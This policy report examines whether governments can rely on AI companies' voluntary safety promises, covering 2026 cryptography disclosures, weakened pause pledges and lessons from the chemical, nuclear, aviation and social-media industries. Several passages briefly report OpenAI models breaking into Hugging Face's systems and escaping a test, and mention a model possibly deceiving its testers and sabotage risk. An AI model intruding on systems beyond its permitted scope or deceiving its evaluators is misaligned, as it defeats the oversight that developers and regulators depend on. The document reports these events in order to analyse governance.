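In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering new legal requirements. She also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before deployment, which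 is close to the question that the surveys leave out.

The delay may be due more to economics than to trust, since Teneo's report describes AI as a core part of the government's growth plan. Until Parliament passes a law, the government depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

### The cryptography disclosures

In 2026, the US government learned about a serious security problem because AI companies chose to report it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed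 to withstand quantum computers.

In conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the results, so the government was also relying on the companies to keep the results secure.

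AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP. In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models.

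The case is fairly good evidence for relying on voluntary disclosure. The June order did not oblige the companies to report what they had found, and by reporting it they risked government interference in their research. The disclosure gave the government time to prepare its public warning of 2 December, which urged organisations to upgrade their encryption.

But this was an easier test of candour than many, because finding a flaw in widely used cryptography is an impressive scientific result and the companies needed to protect their own systems from it too. Officials would learn more from whether a company volunteers an embarrassing discovery, such as evidence that one of its models deceived its testers. They also can't count the discoveries that companies keep to themselves, so a series of helpful disclosures may make voluntary reporting look more complete than it is.

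The request for a pause exposed another weakness. The companies believed that continuing was responsible, while the NSA apparently believed it was dangerous. If an agency can only ask for a pause, the company's judgment prevails when they disagree, even if everyone is honest.

The government may have more influence in private than its published policy implies. VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately rejected or pulled back some frontier models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is accurate, officials rely less on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests, but legislators and the public would have no way to know what standard the agency applies or whether it treats all companies alike.

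By early December, officials were also relying on the companies to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Few people outside the companies and the security agencies could judge whether the reassurance was sound.

### After the November elections

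Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and some soon cited distrust of executives as a reason to legislate. The most prominent case involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, one of the accord's six signatories. On 3 December he testified to the Senate Banking Committee about whether smugglers had diverted his company's advanced chips to China. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said his actions "demonstrate exactly why he cannot be trusted" and that Congress therefore had an obligation to pass laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

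Her complaint was about assurances, which IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* lists by date. In May 2025 Huang said he had seen no evidence of diversion, and that November he said Nvidia had "chased down every single concern". In October 2026 he said Nvidia had studied the chips used by Megaspeed, a customer now under criminal investigation, and "counted every one". At the hearing, he said he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He denied lying and said he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and the hearing did not establish that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime.

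Nvidia gave some of its assurances directly to the government. Warren said that Nvidia had told the Commerce Department in its export licence applications that China's military had no motive to rely on diverted chips, a claim that would have made approval more likely. Huang replied that the company had called such reliance "unlikely", as The New Republic's *Elizabeth Warren Warns Jensen Huang* reports. If officials gave weight to that statement when they approved sales, they were relying on the seller's view of how its customers' government would behave.

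Warren treated Nvidia as an example of why technology billionaires can't police themselves, which is a large conclusion to draw from one company. Huang's statements about chip exports are a good guide to how carefully to read Nvidia's next licence application, but they reveal very little about whether Google or Anthropic tests its models properly. Warren had favoured tighter regulation of big technology companies for years, so the hearing probably did not change her mind. Her view matters because she is expected to chair the committee in the next session, according to Common Dreams' *Warren Puts Trump and Lutnick at Center of 'Huge Corruption Scandal'*.

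The Republican response may be a better sign of how attitudes are shifting. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked Nvidia to preserve its licence applications and board minutes, and agreed with a fellow Republican, Pete Ricketts, who wanted to subpoena board members. They wanted documents they could check, where earlier they might have accepted Huang's account. Trump was milder, saying that scrutiny of Nvidia should be strong and tough but that Huang should be allowed to continue if investigators found nothing significant, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Mocks Elizabeth Warren's Ancestry Claims in 400-Word Rant*.

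Several bills now circulating in Congress would replace parts of the voluntary system. The Associated Press lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" that could stop their systems after a breach, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development.

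Members of Congress have not agreed on which of these ideas to pursue, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that House Democrats who want a select committee on AI may meet resistance from colleagues on the committees that already oversee it. Trump has also objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

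## Have AI companies kept their promises to governments?

AI companies have kept many of their promises to governments, but mostly the easy ones. Several big developers have published safety information late or in little detail, and four have weakened promises to stop developing a model that became too dangerous. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept a promise, because it was vague or the evidence is private. Almost all of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning no law required the companies to make or keep them.

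### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to look for dangers, and have outsiders do the same (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
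- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

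Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

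One indicator came from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. The White House text did not define "empower". The researchers gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection got the point because their teams assessed products before launch and could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, did not.

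OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average score was 53%.

These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published no evidence. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two points out of three, so the others could probably have published more without helping an attacker. Some signatories hardly develop models, and it isn't clear what this promise required of them.

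For policymakers, the most important indicator may be whether a company shared information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on this, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's original name) access to their models. Other companies may have briefed officials privately, in which case those officials would know that the companies had kept their promise, but most legislators would not.

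High scores can mislead too. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but these reports also serve as advertising. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the promises were too vague for a stricter test.

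The study therefore can't establish how many promises the companies broke. It does show that the White House set up no way to find out. The 2026 accord doesn't set one up either. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies could publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway. OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments in February 2025, too late for the study to include.

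### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies made more specific promises in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

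The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether the document exists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai had not, more than a year after the deadline. Both had signed at Seoul (Z.ai was then called Zhipu), so they appear to have broken their promise.

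The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear-cut. Google released the model as a "preview" in March 2025 without a model card, though it said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager", and in late June it published a longer report.

That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part in testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul,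 and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

Google can defend itself on the wording of its promise to report on models, which set no deadline, and it did eventually publish a report. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model and to commit to a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the original promise had not settled either point. But outsiders need a model card when they are deciding whether and how to use a model, even if the company calls the release a preview. Google did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people could use for three weeks without a model card.

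Other companies also published less than critics expected. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because some of OpenAI's other models did better on many benchmarks. The September 2023 version of the White House commitments gave this argument some support, since it covered only models more powerful than the best one a company already had. Google could not easily make the same argument, because it had advertised its model as better than its competitors'.

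### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, the same month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the public that it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on this problem over the next four years. Few safety promises include a number, so this one should have been easy to check.

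The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

If that is right, OpenAI spent most of the first year ignoring its promise. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027. The 20% referred to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which must now be a small part of its total, so OpenAI could in principle make up the shortfall through other teams' alignment research. OpenAI made the promise publicly but doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it is keeping it.

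### Promises to pause

The most important promises are about what a company will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached their danger limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and its Index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute also admits it can't verify what companies report about themselves. But anyone can check this finding by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

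PC Gamer quotes the pause commitment in the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023). The commitment's replacement is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). OpenAI's original wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), and the current wording comes from the framework's second version (April 2025).

| | Earlier promise | Later promise |
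|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up | To delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk |
| OpenAI | To develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below (the top level was "critical") | To have sufficient safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capability, though OpenAI may adjust them if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protection |

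Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need, such as security against the most capable foreign governments.

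Anthropic also argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would then set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

This argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The company says it recognised then that it would struggle to provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed. Its promise was unconditional, but keeping it depended on government help that Anthropic did not control. Policymakers who took the promise at face value were therefore relying partly on their own future cooperation.

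The new conditions leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have equally advanced models, and one competitor takes few precautions. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and its competitors have not all contained the risk. The frontier in 2026 looks much like this, with several developers close together and at least one of them, xAI, receiving an F from the Index. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, still included the conditions about competitors.

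In return, Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts review the report in some circumstances. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress toward them. Policymakers will probably learn more from these reports than they did from the old policy, but they have less assurance about what Anthropic will do if the reports show high risks.

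OpenAI made a narrower change, which lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that the world would then already be at greater risk and that OpenAI's safeguards would do less to reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm that the situation has really changed, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce publicly that it is doing so. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's, which is a weak condition if the competitor has almost none.

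OpenAI weakened its promise of outside checks in the same update. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its test results. The 2025 version says OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Experts were divided on the update as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. But he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he noted it was not strictly required to do.

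OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down since weakening their promises. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company acted after its models got into Hugging Face's systems and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic had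 delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and had said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

These delays are better evidence of responsibility than a promise, because the companies lost time in a close race. They also show that a company can stop some work without every competitor agreeing to stop, which weakens the argument that unilateral pauses are unrealistic. However, OpenAI paused only after its models had escaped from a test, and it decided for itself what to stop and for how long. Officials also have little evidence of how much work stopped beyond the companies' own accounts.

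### Broken, revised or kept only in letter

A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what it said while the promise still stands, but some breaches matter much more than others. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several failures to follow its own policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, which hardly matters. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which is more serious because such tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated those abilities. Anthropic found and published these failures itself, so they should count against it less than hidden ones would.

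In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic showed more integrity by officially abandoning the commitments than it would have by silently breaking them later, which seems right. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had also called their frameworks living documents, so policymakers had some warning that the promises might change.

Openly weakening a promise can still count against a company. Suppose that, under pressure from competitors, a responsible company would do so 40% of the time and an irresponsible one 80% of the time. The revision would then halve the odds that the company is responsible, and an official who had put the probability at 0.7 would lower it to 0.54. In the earlier worked example, one broken promise would lower it from 0.7 to about 0.23.

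The larger effect is that even officials who still think Anthropic is honest can no longer rely on it to pause alone, because it has said that it might not. Any policy that depended on the old promise needs to be replaced.

How much notice a company gives before changing a promise also matters, as does how close the promise was to taking effect. Anthropic allows itself to publish a new version of its policy on the day it comes into force. It did this with version 3.0, so a government relying on the old version had no time to respond. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold in the old policy for AI that can automate AI research. It judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, and it published a report on the risk of that model sabotaging its work. Anthropic also says that the situation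 it feared, in which it would have to stop while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Still, officials should treat dropping a promise just before having to keep it as almost the same as breaking it.

Keeping only the letter of a promise is arguably a worse sign than openly revising it, because the company still takes credit for keeping it. Anthropic openly revised its pledge to pause and gave up the credit for it. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments, although it had published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card too late for the model's first users. How much this should count against a company depends on how clear the promise's purpose was, and governments share the blame when they accept vague wording. Officials can make the next promise clearer by setting a deadline and specifying exactly what the company must publish.

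### Did the promises raise standards?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they led companies to do things that governments later made compulsory. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first framework for managing catastrophic risks. In December 2023, OpenAI described its own as one way of meeting its White House commitments (OpenAI (2023), reproduced by the AGORA archive). California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. By May 2026, OpenAI was carrying parts of its voluntary framework into a new document explaining how it aligns with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI (2026)).

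Anthropic also credits its policy with changing its own practices. To meet its standard for models that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, it developed better filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar filters. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist, and no law required them when Anthropic began the work.

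It is harder to show that companies behaved better because of their promises to governments. In the White House study, the first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The Future of Life Institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may explain some of the recent improvements.

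Promises can also do harm if they make legislation seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The White House commitments were meant to serve until regulation arrived, but the federal government still relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the Index that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

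Even so, policymakers should be careful about judging companies only by the promises they break. Anthropic's retreat drew some of the harshest criticism in the Index, yet the company received the highest overall grade, a C+. DeepSeek, which had no published framework, received an F. If officials penalise companies for weakening ambitious promises but ignore those that never made any, a company's safest strategy is to promise very little.

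Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework and follow it. California has done so, and a dispute over whether a company followed its own framework can now become a legal complaint, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. But companies still write most of their frameworks' contents, so they can promise less than they used to and still comply with the law.

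## What do older industries show about companies policing themselves?

Companies in older industries have sometimes policed themselves well, mostly where a regulator was ready to step in if they failed. American nuclear operators set up and paid for their own inspection body, which probably made their plants safer. The chemical industry's best-known programme began with no inspectors and no real penalties, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other firms. Boeing and Facebook had formal legal arrangements with their regulators, but the regulators still learned of serious failures too late.

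### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Trade associations tend to adopt environmental codes when citizens and government think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted, as Jennifer Nash observed in a National Academies volume. US chemical companies were in that position in the 1980s. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

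The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, told companies to keep reducing waste and let each one decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but a decade later it had expelled nobody. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Under AI safety frameworks, each developer likewise chooses its own danger limits and mostly judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

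King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, from 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

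King and Lenox found no evidence that members of the programme improved faster than non-members. In their simpler analyses members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms. They therefore cautioned against concluding that the programme had made things worse.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members suggests that Responsible Care did not cause it. Lenox later attributed the drop to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures without a comparison group. Its *Responsible Care Environmental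 Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but to judge the program, an official would also need to know what other companies did.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggested that membership gave these firms a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, an official who knew only that a firm had joined should have thought slightly worse of that firm.

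Later studies disagree about whether the programme did any good. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. Using its main method, the paper estimated a reduction of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Using another method, it estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

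If both results are right, one explanation is that accidents kill a company's own workers and wreck its own equipment, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers similarly have a strong interest in preventing the theft of a model and a weaker one in preventing harms that fall mainly on the public. Policymakers should therefore not assume that a developer that guards well against theft also guards well against those harms.

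From 2005 the association required outside certification, which answered an obvious criticism of the original programme but doesn't seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Either study could have missed a small benefit. Certifiers checked companies' management systems, and a company can have the right procedures and still pollute. The White House accord's AI auditors could have the same problem if they only confirm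 that a company has controls.

Responsible Care did help the industry in another way. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how chemical companies' share prices changed in the five days after an accident at another firm. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. After Bhopal the figure rose to about 1.1%, and once Responsible Care began it was negligible. They checked whether the drop came from investors forgetting Bhopal and found no significant sign of it.

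Investors may have been right to worry less if members were having fewer accidents and handling them better. But members were not cleaning up their pollution any faster, so the programme protected the industry's reputation without fixing one of the main things people disliked about it. Policymakers could likewise mistake a calmer public or stock market for evidence that AI companies' safety work is succeeding.

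### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had more to lose from one company's mistake. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that every company licensed to run a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes how INPO changed an industry whose safety practices had been appalling.

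The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site and another three or four preparing, writing and reviewing its report.

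INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

A bad grade also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. The insurer required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss dropping any utility that did.

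INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. INPO met the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular sites. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO was willing to act against one of its own members, but it took more than three years to force out the people responsible, even with a regulator's help.

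The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made the nuclear industry safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell significantly over three decades, and the industry cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care in one respect, because every operator belonged to INPO and nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout, so its inspections may explain some of the improvement.

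The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. In its review of 2010, the group noted that the NRC had launched 14 special inspections that year after troubling events at nuclear plants. It said many of these events happened because owners, and often the NRC itself, had tolerated known problems.

INPO shared its grades only with the utilities' executives and site managers and with the insurer. Its former chief executive, James Ellis, said this confidentiality helped make INPO effective, presumably because people speak more openly when their words won't be published. But a member of Congress who wanted to know which plants were badly run could not find out from INPO. The regulator had some grounds for trust under this arrangement, while everyone else had to rely on the regulator's judgment.

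### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work, because it lacks the staff to do it all itself. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it ran a large unit of its own employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. They had the access and expertise that outside inspectors often lack.

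Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In its final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The FAA had delegated some of its oversight to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. Some of them knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they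 had perceived undue pressure at work.

The FAA also made mistakes. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, a problem that more information would not have fixed.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but returned some control to the FAA. The FAA now has to approve the individuals a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and must assign them advisers from its own staff. The law bans companies from interfering with these individuals' work. Manufacturers also have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input. The FAA has to review the assumptions behind new and critical design features before it delegates work on them.

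Employees who test their own company's AI models don't formally act for a regulator, so if a manager would rather not report a bad result, they have even less protection than Boeing's representatives had.

### Facebook's consent order

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, finalised an order settling charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information. It also required the company to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook agreed to these terms, but unlike a voluntary commitment, they were legally binding, and the company could face civil penalties for breaking them.

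The outside assessments did not prevent a scandal. Facebook learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on many of its users. The accounting firm PwC nevertheless told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the two years to February 2017. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

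In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends when users thought they had restricted it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty any regulator had imposed until then. Facebook's share price rose when newspapers first reported the settlement, apparently because investors had feared something worse. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it did too little to change the company's incentives.

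The case still gives some support to binding promises. The FTC had a written order to enforce, and when Facebook broke it, the agency imposed stricter terms, including a privacy committee on the company's board and regular compliance certifications from Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. But seven years passed between the first order and the penalty, which is a long time in AI.

### Inspections and threats

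Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes individual companies keep promises to police themselves. Their sample was US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Those facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were inspecting them and their competitors heavily, and less likely to when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment.

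This fits responsive regulation's advice to begin with persuasion, provided that inspectors keep visiting. The finding is a correlation, and the facilities that volunteered may have differed from others in ways the data did not capture. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

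The US government has asked AI companies for many commitments but does little routine inspection, so it lacks the surveillance under which Short and Toffel found that companies kept their commitments.

### How frontier AI compares

Andrew King, who worked on the pollution and share-price studies, has compared a wider range of schemes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation. INPO had both, the original Responsible Care had little of either, and the American arrangements for frontier AI fall somewhere between the two.

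| | INPO, around 2010 | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 firms | 6 companies |
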